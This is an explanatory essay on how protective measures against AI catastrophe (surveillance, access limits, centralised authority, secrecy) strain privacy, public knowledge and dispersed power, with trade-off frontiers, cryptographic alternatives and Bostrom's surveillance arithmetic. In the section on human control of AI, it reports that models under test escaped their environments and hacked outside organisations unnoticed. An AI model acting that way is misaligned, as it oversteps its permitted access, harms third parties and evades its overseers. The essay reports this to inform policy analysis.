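# When protecting against AI catastrophe weakens privacy, public knowledge or the spread of power

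## Six things to protect and how a measure for one affects another

Protective measures against AI catastrophe are the rules, institutions and technical systems that governments, companies and laboratories use to lower the risk of biological attack, cyberattack or loss of control over AI. Examples include a DNA manufacturer checking its customers' orders for dangerous sequences, an AI company scanning conversations for signs of weapons work, and a regulator's power to stop the release of a model. Many of these measures work by watching people, denying some of them access, concentrating authority or withholding information. A measure that makes a pandemic less likely can therefore reduce people's privacy, limit what the public knows or give officials power that is hard to restrain.

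Writers define "catastrophe" differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for eventual recovery, and "existential" for harms from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses "catastrophe" only for the existential kind. Both accounts class permanent dictatorship as existential, along with extinction. The abuse of a protective measure could therefore, at its worst, be as serious a catastrophe as the one the measure was supposed to prevent.

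### The six values

Privacy is a person's ability to decide who learns what about them and what others may do with that information. Lawyers and philosophers have never agreed on one definition, but the harms are easier to name. Bales mentions blackmail and governments that use surveillance to identify protesters. A person can also lose privacy without anyone opening a file or tapping a phone, since AI systems can infer facts about people's mental health from their social media posts.

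Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, share and check information well enough to form sound beliefs and act on them. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, defined it by the threats a society can fend off. Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, defines it more broadly, by how well a society can generate and handle trustworthy information. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* lists the systems involved: journalism, scientific research, digital platforms and messaging apps. People suffer when these systems work badly in an emergency. For example, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of COVID-19 made a united public response harder to organise, according to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of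 Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

Power is dispersed when no small group has so much capability or authority that others can no longer check it. The opposite is concentration of power, and Chile offers an example of its harm. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to chart the strength of state and society in twelve countries over time. In its chart for Chile, state power rises sharply at the 1973 coup while society's power drops sharply, and the two move back towards balance only after the 1990 transition.

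Biosecurity is protection against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Bales points to a history of accidental leaks even from highly secure facilities. As an example of how deadly a pathogen can be, the 1918 influenza, a natural pandemic, killed 50 to 100 million people, according to Grey and Segerie.

Cybersecurity means protecting computer systems, and the data and services that depend on them, from intrusion and sabotage. The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million, according to a health department review that Bales cites.

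Human control of AI means that people can correct or stop AI systems that act against their operators' intentions. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, so its incidents fall short of loss of control. They are still a fair example of the harm, because the three organisations its models attacked had not noticed.

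### Four means and what each one strains

Most protective measures rely on some mixture of four means: seeing, excluding, centralising and concealing.

Seeing means collecting more information about what people do, such as which DNA they order, what they ask a chatbot or how many AI chips they run. It helps biosecurity, cybersecurity and human control of AI, because people must notice an attack or a runaway system before they can stop it. It reduces privacy directly and threatens dispersed power indirectly, because whoever holds the records can use them against critics. Oversight is a limited remedy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with robust oversight institutions frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. It adds that private companies build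 many of the components, and that a private supplier can lend legitimacy to surveillance that would count as extra-legal if the state ran it.

Excluding means restricting a dangerous tool, material or place to fewer people. It helps biosecurity and cybersecurity by keeping the means of attack away from those most likely to misuse them. It works against the spread of power, because the people inside gain a capability that everyone else lacks, and it reduces privacy somewhat, since applicants must prove who they are. Exclusion can also weaken the very thing it is meant to protect. OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Delangue's business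 depends on openness, but his point holds regardless, because a hospital that cannot use the best model cannot use it to find the holes in its own network.

Centralising gives one body authority that many bodies held before, or that nobody held. It helps biosecurity, cybersecurity and human control of AI where a single gap is enough for disaster, because one authority can close gaps and act quickly. It almost by definition makes power less dispersed, and it removes rivals who might have noticed the authority's mistakes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes giving government the power to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous. He would limit this power to four named risks and add safeguards against political favouritism, which amounts to conceding that the power invites such favouritism.

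Concealing means sharing information with fewer people, for instance by withholding a pathogen's genetic sequence or details of an unrepaired software flaw. It helps biosecurity and cybersecurity by denying attackers information they could use. It weakens epistemic security because outsiders cannot check the withheld information, and it weakens dispersed power because those who keep the secret also decide what everyone else may know about their conduct. It can also weaken human control of AI. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only after OpenAI published its own, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had kept its incidents secret.

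Most real measures combine two or more means. An AI company that gives only vetted biologists access to its strongest model excludes everyone else, sees the applicants' credentials and perhaps their later work, and may conceal how it chose them. Judging such a scheme only as "access control" would miss about half of its drawbacks.

### How AI sharpens the conflict from both ends

Societies weighed security against liberty long before computers. AI makes the choice harder because it may give more people destructive capabilities, and it also makes large populations easier to watch and rule.

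On destructive capability, Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person with AI assistance could do what once took teams of experts and significant resources. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of companies and institutes with contributors from abroad, also says that more capable AI lowers the barriers to high-risk activities. The strongest evidence concerns computers. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, though they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. On biology, they report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. Those tests did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues say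 it is hard to tell how much the need for materials still holds attackers back.

Opinion has moved quickly. In early 2025 Bales thought that language models probably did not raise the risk of biological weapons by much. By 2026 Amodei considered the threat to cybersecurity proven, based on Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, and thought biological risks might soon follow. If that is right, privacy becomes harder to protect. Police can watch a few dozen known suspects under warrant, but when thousands of people with no record could mount an attack, such warrants catch few of them and the pressure grows to watch everybody.

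Watching everybody used to be expensive because it took informers, clerks and people to read the files. Amodei describes a system that could analyse widely available information at massive scale and infer the most private details of every citizen's life, which existing civil liberties law did not anticipate. Grey and Segerie suggest that such surveillance could support authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people.

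States have also needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and this dependence has protected citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that it drove states to build more inclusive and responsive institutions, and that it may do more than elections to keep governments attentive. A government whose AI systems did the work and fought the wars would need its people less. Amodei makes a similar point about armies, arguing that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to refuse an unlawful order. No state has yet replaced its workers and soldiers with AI, and this half of the argument rests on history and extrapolation, while the cyber half is supported by tests and incidents.

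A state can fail its people by being too weak or too dominant. The "narrow corridor" in the chart that includes Chile comes from a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives where state and society are both strong and restrain each other. In the same set of charts, the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a state too weak to do much for anyone, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor as the state comes to dominate society. People who worry only about attackers tend to overlook the danger of a dominant state, while people who worry only about the state tend to overlook the danger of a weak one.

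### Why the two groups are only a first sorting

Dividing the six values into two groups, with privacy, epistemic security and dispersed power in one and biosecurity, cybersecurity and human control of AI in the other, helps identify possible conflicts to check. But measures that protect one group don't always weaken the other, because values in the two groups also support one another.

Cybersecurity protects privacy, because an intruder who steals medical records invades the privacy of every patient in them. Epistemic security protects against pandemics, as its failures during COVID-19 showed. Seger (2023) argues that a society needs some threshold level of epistemic security to prepare for the crises it faces, and that this threshold is rising (*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). On that view, a secretive biosecurity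 programme that lost the public's trust could leave a country worse prepared for an outbreak than before.

Values on the same side can also conflict. A rule that makes politicians publish their finances reduces their privacy to keep power in check. Efforts to protect public knowledge can turn into control over what the public hears. *Epistemic security*, guidance from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), recommends independent oversight and sunset clauses (fixed dates on which a power lapses) to prevent misuse of the word "security" in this field.

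Another reason to look at all six together is Bales's argument that the harms of AI could interact, making their joint effect much greater than the sum of their separate effects. For example, disinformation weakens trust in elections, and weaker elections make it easier for a small group to keep power it took in an emergency. Bales claims only that such a chain is plausible enough to take seriously, but a review that scores a measure on each value separately and then adds up the scores would miss it.

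### From a threat to a decision

Judging a protective measure takes five steps, and the order matters, because each step narrows what the next has to consider.

The first step is to state the threat: who would do the harm, with what, and through which stages. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one stage of a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. For example, a model's expert-level answers to virology questions are evidence about knowledge, but they don't show whether a novice could obtain the materials, grow the agent and release it.

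After stating the threat, one can estimate the coverage needed, meaning the share of people, orders or machines that the measure must reach to work. If only half of all DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker may just use the other half. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies could require near-universal surveillance. A narrow measure may be enough for a threat that depends on a chokepoint, a step that an attacker must take but few other people do.

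The next step is to compare the measure with its alternatives, including doing nothing new. A measure that seems to force a choice between safety and privacy may just be poorly designed. The test is whether it lies on the trade-off frontier, meaning that no available design does better on one value without doing worse on another.

The chosen design still needs limits against abuse before it starts to operate. The most common danger is function creep, the gradual use of a power or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. For example, a database that a health ministry builds to trace outbreaks also records who met whom, so it could later be used to monitor people's associations.

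Finally, somebody has to decide, usually on thin evidence. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The World Internet Conference report says the conditions that could trigger the gravest AI risks are still not understood well enough. Whoever approves a measure under this uncertainty should write down what they expect it to achieve and what finding would lead them to withdraw it.

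## Telling a real trade-off from an avoidable one

Officials who propose a protective measure often say that safety requires giving up some privacy or openness. Economists have a test for whether a better design could avoid that loss.

### Dominance and the frontier

An evaluator can score every available design on each value that matters, with higher scores for better results. Design X dominates design Y if X scores at least as well as Y on every value and better on at least one. The trade-off frontier is the set of designs that no available design dominates. A sacrifice of privacy for safety is avoidable when the proposed design is not on this frontier.

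In an invented case, a health ministry has three systems to choose from for catching biological attacks. Design A stops 90% of attacks and exposes the records of a million people to officials. Design B stops 80% and exposes 1,000 people. Design C stops 70% and exposes 50,000. C is simply worse than B, since it stops fewer attacks and exposes fifty times as many people. Choosing between A and B involves a real trade-off, because A halves the share of attacks that succeed, from 20% to 10%, but exposes 999,000 more people. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth it, for instance by working out how likely an attack would have to be for A's extra protection to outweigh the extra exposure.

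C would have looked reasonable if the ministry had compared it only with A, because neither dominates the other. A minister who had never heard of B might well have picked C as the moderate option. So the first question to ask about a painful choice is which other designs people considered.

The test has weaknesses, though. A design that stopped 81% of attacks and exposed 900,000 people would also lie on the frontier, because A exposes more people and B stops fewer attacks. Yet it would stop only one percentage point more attacks than B while exposing 899,000 more people. The result also depends on which values the ministry scores. Suppose B keeps its records in one office under the interior minister, while C leaves them with forty separate hospitals. If the ministry counts dispersed power as a value, C does better than B on that value, so B no longer dominates it. The scores are also estimates.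 If B could stop anywhere from 65% to 85% of attacks, C might stop more than B.

### Whether governments already sit on the frontier

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule applied the frontier to the debate over counter-terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They described a curve along which more liberty means less security, and the reverse. They argued that a government should pick the point on the curve with the greatest combined benefit, and that when an attack makes people value security more, a rational government gives up some liberty to get it. They concluded that judges should not second-guess security policy and that governments deserve wide latitude in emergencies.

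That conclusion holds only if the government is already on the curve. In *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009), Stuart Macdonald, a law lecturer at Swansea University, quotes Posner and Vermeule on this assumption. They accept that policymakers can sometimes raise security without reducing liberty, but they find it "plausible to assume that advanced liberal democracies rarely overlook such opportunities".

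Macdonald answers with opportunities that democracies did overlook. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and 95% were not inspected, though opening a container hardly affects anyone's liberty. In his other main example, a government could have restored liberty without reducing security. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the British Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, found this power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, because the authorities were dealing with British suspects without it. Baroness Hale reasoned that if Britain did not need to lock up suspects who were its own nationals, it did not need to lock up the foreign suspects either.

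Both examples are less clear-cut than Macdonald suggests. Inspecting millions of containers costs money and delays trade, so the American government may have been on a frontier with a third axis that the graph leaves out. The Law Lords' reasoning shows that Britain treated similar threats differently, but a harsher government could have removed that inconsistency by detaining Britons too. Still, both examples count against the assumption. Governments weigh money, trade and blame alongside security and liberty, and they have little reason to look for ways to increase liberty without reducing security when the beneficiaries are foreign suspects who can't vote.

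In *Security and Liberty*, Vermeule (2014) replied that the thesis ought to be common ground and is entirely consistent with policies below the frontier. He is right about the frontier, whose existence an introduction to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) on the book had already called "unassailable". In this form, however, the thesis no longer supports the deference to government that the book recommends. If a government may be well below the frontier, the frontier's existence doesn't show that a particular measure had to reduce liberty, and a court has good reason to ask about the alternatives. But Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, warns that critics can often respond only after the fact, and that an executive's control over state secrets can obstruct even that.

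### Who loses the liberty and who gains the safety

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron set out his objections to the image of a balance between liberty and security in a 2003 article and restated them in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010). In his first example, a driver who has to wear a seat belt gives up a little freedom and gets a little safety in return. Airport security is similar, since all passengers go through the checks and all are safer for them. In another example, a passenger sees some Muslim men praying before a flight and makes a fuss, and the men have to leave the plane. The men lose some liberty, but any added safety goes to the other passengers. A graph that adds up everybody's liberty on one axis cannot distinguish this case from the seat belt.

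A security measure may not make people safer. Waldron writes of sacrificing a few people's liberty so that the rest may "be (or at least feel) more safe". A measure can also make people less safe. In July 2005, London police watching for a repeat of that month's attacks shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician. His death counts as a loss of security, but accounts of what a measure achieves usually leave such losses out.

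These cases rest on a claim about rights that Waldron borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that no "social entity" exists that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only individual people with their own lives. Rights are supposed to limit what the majority may take from individuals, so treating a right as one more good to exchange defeats its purpose. A defender of balancing can answer that the potential victims of an attack have rights too. Macdonald mentions this reply but thinks it only raises hard questions about conflicting rights, which the image of balance is poorly suited to settling.

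Waldron's objection is weaker in one respect when the threat is catastrophic. An engineered pandemic would kill people in the watched minority too, so they share in the benefit of prevention far more than the men on the plane did. The loss of privacy can still fall on a few people. In the ministry's case, suppose that B's 1,000 exposed people are all foreign-born biologists, while C's 50,000 are a random sample of the population. If the ministry scores privacy separately for each group, B no longer dominates C, because the biologists do worse under B. Scoring by group makes dominance rarer and decisions harder, but a single total would not show which group loses privacy.

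### The shapes a conflict can take

Posner and Vermeule's curve suggests a smooth exchange, in which each gain for one value brings a small loss for the other. Some conflicts work this way. For example, if a laboratory supplier keeps purchase records for two years instead of one, investigators can trace a few more buyers, but a few more customers are left exposed. In such cases, a compromise between the two positions is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement.

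A half-measure is a terrible way to settle a conflict with a threshold, where partial coverage gives almost no protection. A register of half the world's AI chips would fail because a dangerous developer could use the other half, just as a dangerous buyer could avoid DNA screening if only half the suppliers did it. The register would intrude on many chip owners and protect hardly anyone, while doing nothing would be almost as safe and would intrude on no one. Someone who faces a threshold should either accept the burdens of nearly full coverage or look for a different measure. A quick way to detect a threshold is to ask how much protection would remain if the measure reached only half of its targets.

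One measure can serve two values. Strong encryption supports both privacy and cybersecurity because it stops both prying officials and criminal gangs from reading a hospital's files. It can still hinder police who need a plotter's messages, so the other four values need checking before anyone concludes that the measure involves no trade-off.

Conflicts also arise within one group of values. A national register of every laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens helps biosecurity inspectors but also gives hackers a single file to steal. A measure can even help and harm the same value. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that removing virology from an AI system might hold back both a bioterrorist and scientists trying to combat a disease.

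In the remaining shape, the harm arrives later than the benefit. For example, function creep can lead to an outbreak database being used against dissidents ten years later. An assessment that ends with the emergency will include all of the benefit and almost none of the harm. One measure can combine several shapes. The chip register has a threshold in its coverage, and it would also cause delayed harm if a later government misused it.

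### Answering one question without revealing the rest

A trade-off that is real today may become avoidable once somebody invents a better design. One approach is to collect less information for the same purpose. A doorman who checks a driver's licence needs to know only whether the customer is old enough, but he sees everything else on the card because a birth date cut out of it would prove nothing. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the bundling problem. A related copy problem is that whoever receives information can usually reuse it as they like. Societies often respond by appointing a trusted overseer, who then knows more than anyone else and also needs watching.

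Trask and colleagues use "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce preset rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and how they may use it. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents. Cryptography can similarly limit what people learn from data.

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of an unusual pneumonia they have between them, but none wants to reveal its own count. The counts are 4, 9 and 2. Each hospital splits its count into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

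| | Piece held by hospital 1 | Piece held by hospital 2 | Piece held by hospital 3 | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital 1 | 31 | −12 | −15 | 4 |
| From hospital 2 | −20 | 8 | 21 | 9 |
| From hospital 3 | 5 | 17 | −20 | 2 |
| Sum each hospital announces | 16 | 13 | −14 | |

The announced sums add up to 15, the true total, and no hospital has shown its count to another. This is a simplified version of secure multi-party computation. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, as the hours do on a clock, so nobody can infer the size of the original number from the pieces.

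Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts. The hospitals have solved only one, input privacy, by using random pieces to keep the raw numbers hidden during the calculation. Output privacy stops people from working out the inputs from the answer. The hospitals lack it, because two of them could subtract their combined counts from 15 and learn the third. Differential privacy would strictly limit such inferences by adding a little random noise to the total, but this would make the answer less exact. Any hospital could have typed in zero, so input verification is needed to show that the counts came from genuine records. Output verification would show that everyone did the sum correctly. Flow governance determines who can change the question, for example from "how many cases?" to "which patients?".

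In the ministry's case, a design of this kind might run A's checks over a million encrypted records and reveal only the 1,000 that triggered an alarm. If it stopped 90% of attacks, it would dominate A, B and C, and the ministry would no longer have to choose between A and B. Cryptographic screening of DNA orders and proposals to leave logs of AI conversations with the customer are based on the same idea.

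### Favouring defensive technology

Another way to move the frontier is to make attacks less damaging, so that a society needs less surveillance and fewer restrictions. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that create it. They model this on promoting low-emission technology to combat climate change. They credit the concept to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but the practice may be much older. Sandberg's chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities in order to make aggression impractical.

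In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political condition by calling for faster work on technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a powerful centre. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to pursue each hacker, and that faster vaccines reduce the need to go after people who spread a disease.

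In a pandemic where each infected person would infect three others, a country has to prevent two thirds of infections before the outbreak shrinks. Suppose that filters and better ventilation, which require no surveillance, prevent half. Each infected person then infects 1.5 others, and tests, masks and staying at home have to prevent only a third of the remaining infections. A voluntary programme might achieve that, whereas preventing two thirds without the filters and ventilation might require compulsion.

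Buterin also thinks defence supports freedom more generally. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that where defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. His favourite example of the opposite is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised. This is weak evidence, since Albania is also mountainous and spent four decades under a dictator. The narrower claim, that good defences remove some of the reasons for surveillance, does not depend on the Swiss example.

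Bernardi and colleagues reach a similar recommendation because restricting AI itself blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adapting society at three later points. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to spot the emails, and plant false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in gains less. The better such measures work, the more openly a society can safely share AI.

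### Where these remedies fall short

Better designs may not exist when a decision is due. Trask and colleagues admitted in 2020 that their field lacked the general-purpose software it needed for widespread use, and that computing on fully encrypted data was slow even for simple tasks. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build the defences. He responds with two measures that he calls temporary stopgaps. He would first make people legally liable for the damage their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. This would divide authority among three bodies and apply to everyone equally, but it is still a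 form of central control, which Buterin distrusts.

Funding is also a problem. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) argues that safety is a public good, which markets undersupply, and objects that Buterin had not said how to change this. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen, a physicist, thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's later essay proposes new ways to fund public goods, but he concedes that his earlier schemes tended to reward popularity or personal ties.

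It is also hard to say which technologies are defensive. Nielsen notes that many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Bengio and colleagues give the more pressing example of tools that find software flaws for defenders but may also help attackers, and how to favour defence remains an open question. One option is to give defenders better access than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out a framework for doing so in cybersecurity, but concedes that levels of access are difficult to justify or calibrate without rigorous threat models.

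Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make once somebody knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid learning them, and no amount of defensive technology removes the conflict between that policy and open science.

Information can leak even from a careful system. Trask and colleagues say that the copy problem can never truly be solved, and that people with enough other data have sometimes de-anonymised a database. Small disclosures also add up. If an official asks for the hospitals' exact total of cases before and after one patient arrives, the difference reveals whether that patient has the disease. Officials may also ask many more questions if the system makes each one seem harmless.

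This cryptography also doesn't settle who chooses the question that the data is used to answer. Trask and colleagues ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal, and acknowledge that someone could analyse people's online activity while keeping it perfectly encrypted and still use the results to manipulate them. A police force could learn who attended a protest without reading anything else about anyone. The technology can require several independent parties to agree before the question changes, but this protects people only if the government does not appoint all of them.

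## How much surveillance a threat would require and what it would catch

The number of people a protective measure has to watch depends on how many could carry out an attack, how many of them would want to, and how many successful attacks a society could survive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that it could one day be necessary to watch everybody.

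### The argument for watching everybody

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but other physicists would have found the same method. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make, and a later weapon may be easy to make.

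The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this worry. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most abhorred crimes, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, the undeterrable attackers, would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

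Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone acts responsibly, but the technology has a hidden danger | Hardly, since nobody means any harm |
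| Type 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction is so easy that a few undeterrable attackers bring it about | Yes |
| Type 2a | A "safe first strike" with nuclear weapons | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Little, and states with more control over their people might fight worse wars |
| Type 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Seldom, since the damage builds up slowly and states can punish polluters afterwards |

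The case for watching everybody therefore rests on Type 1, and it has five premises:

1. Technology continues to develop.
2. At some point it lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
3. Of the many people who could then do so, a few would, whatever the punishment.
4. States cannot at present reliably stop such people beforehand.
5. No milder remedy would work against every technology of this kind.

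If all five are true, general protection requires states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack.

Bostrom supports the last premise by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Deterrence fails against people who don't care about punishment, even if the police are certain to catch them. Censorship is at best a temporary fix, because other scientists can rediscover what a censor suppresses. Controlling materials works for uranium but could not work for a material as common as glass. Changing people's motives would work only if it reached almost every potential attacker in the world.

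Bostrom illustrates sufficient policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, round the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the video and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

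Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, watching everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He gives the $140 as an example of where the price might go and does not derive it. But cameras, data storage and AI analysis keep getting cheaper, so cost is unlikely to rule out such a system for long.

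Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, though readers often take him to be proposing it. That reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so someone who gives the hypothesis a 2% chance should be moved only a little. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance, and he leaves out most of the drawbacks because they are already well known.

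Bostrom's argument about timing bears most on present decisions. A dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse system from being built in a panic.

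### How many attacks the police would have to stop

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. The calculation below assumes exactly one in a million. The other inputs are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

If one person in a million can't be deterred from attacking, there are 8,000 such people among the world's 8 billion. If one in 1,000 of them has the skill, materials and patience to act, the world should expect eight attempts. Suppose a single success would be devastating, and the police stop each attempt with probability *q*, independently of the others. They stop all eight with probability *q*⁸. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, *q*⁸ has to be at least 0.99, so the police would have to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99.87% or more.

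| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds if police stop 90% | The same if police stop 99% | Share police must stop to keep the chance under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 8 | 57% | 7.7% | 99.87% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 55% | 99.987% |
| 8,000 | practically certain | practically certain | 99.9999% |

These demands are extraordinary, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, as Bostrom points out. They also get stricter over time, because if eight attempts came every year, a 1% annual risk would add up to about 40% over fifty years. The attempts may not be independent either, since a flaw in the monitoring software could let several plotters through at once.

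By the same arithmetic, surveillance in one country would be inadequate. If a system stopped every attack inside its territory and attackers were spread evenly across the world, it could leave out only about ten million people, roughly the population of Portugal, before the chance of a successful attack elsewhere passed 1%. Plotters would presumably move to the uncovered country, so the real limit would be even lower.

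Interception has to be nearly perfect in this calculation because so many people have the means to attack. If controls on materials reduced that number a hundredfold, the expected number of attempts would fall from 8 to 0.08, and the police would need to stop only about 87% of them. If the controls reduced it 800-fold, the risk would be under 1% even with no interception. An official who is told that a threat requires near-total surveillance should ask how far a less burdensome control, applied earlier in the plot, would reduce the number of attempts.

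### Why fewer would-be attackers might barely help

Bostrom argues that halving the number of undeterrable attackers would cut Type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10%. He doesn't write out the calculation, but the estimate follows from his assumption about how destructive a new technology might be.

Let *N* be the number of people who would use the technology to attack, and *K* the number of attackers it takes to devastate civilisation. Killing 15% of humanity would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only one if each could kill everyone. Since nobody knows which kind of technology will arrive, Bostrom gives *K* a log-uniform distribution, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so *K* is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If *K* ranges from 1 to 10ᴰ, the chance that *N* attackers are enough is log₁₀*N* divided by *D*.

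Halving the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers log₁₀*N* from 3.90 to 3.60. *D* cancels out, so the risk falls by 0.30 out of 3.90, or 7.7%. Halving always subtracts 0.30, so the reduction would be 10% if the starting number were 1,000 and 5% if it were a million. These figures match Bostrom's range.

The result assumes that nobody stops the attackers. Suppose one success is enough to cause the catastrophe, but the police have a 99.87% chance of stopping each attempt. Eight attempts then carry a risk of about 1%, and halving them to four cuts it to about 0.5%, as intuition suggests. Programmes that turn people away from mass violence therefore reduce the risk far more alongside good policing than without it. For the same reason, if surveillance creates extremists, as some critics expect, it would undo part of the protection it provides.

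### Objections and replies

Critics have attacked most of the premises. The simplest objection is that hardly anybody wants mass destruction. Terrorists usually want something else, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and a government can sometimes bargain with them. Groups that want to end the world for its own sake are tiny and often incompetent. Bostrom replies that in a large enough population some people will choose almost any action, however self-defeating, and he mentions that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These cases support his claim about motives, but they also support the critics' point about competence, since neither group managed to kill large numbers of people with such weapons. One in 1,000 could easily be far too high an estimate of the fraction with the means to act today, but the true fraction could rise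 if AI systems supply the competence that such groups have lacked.

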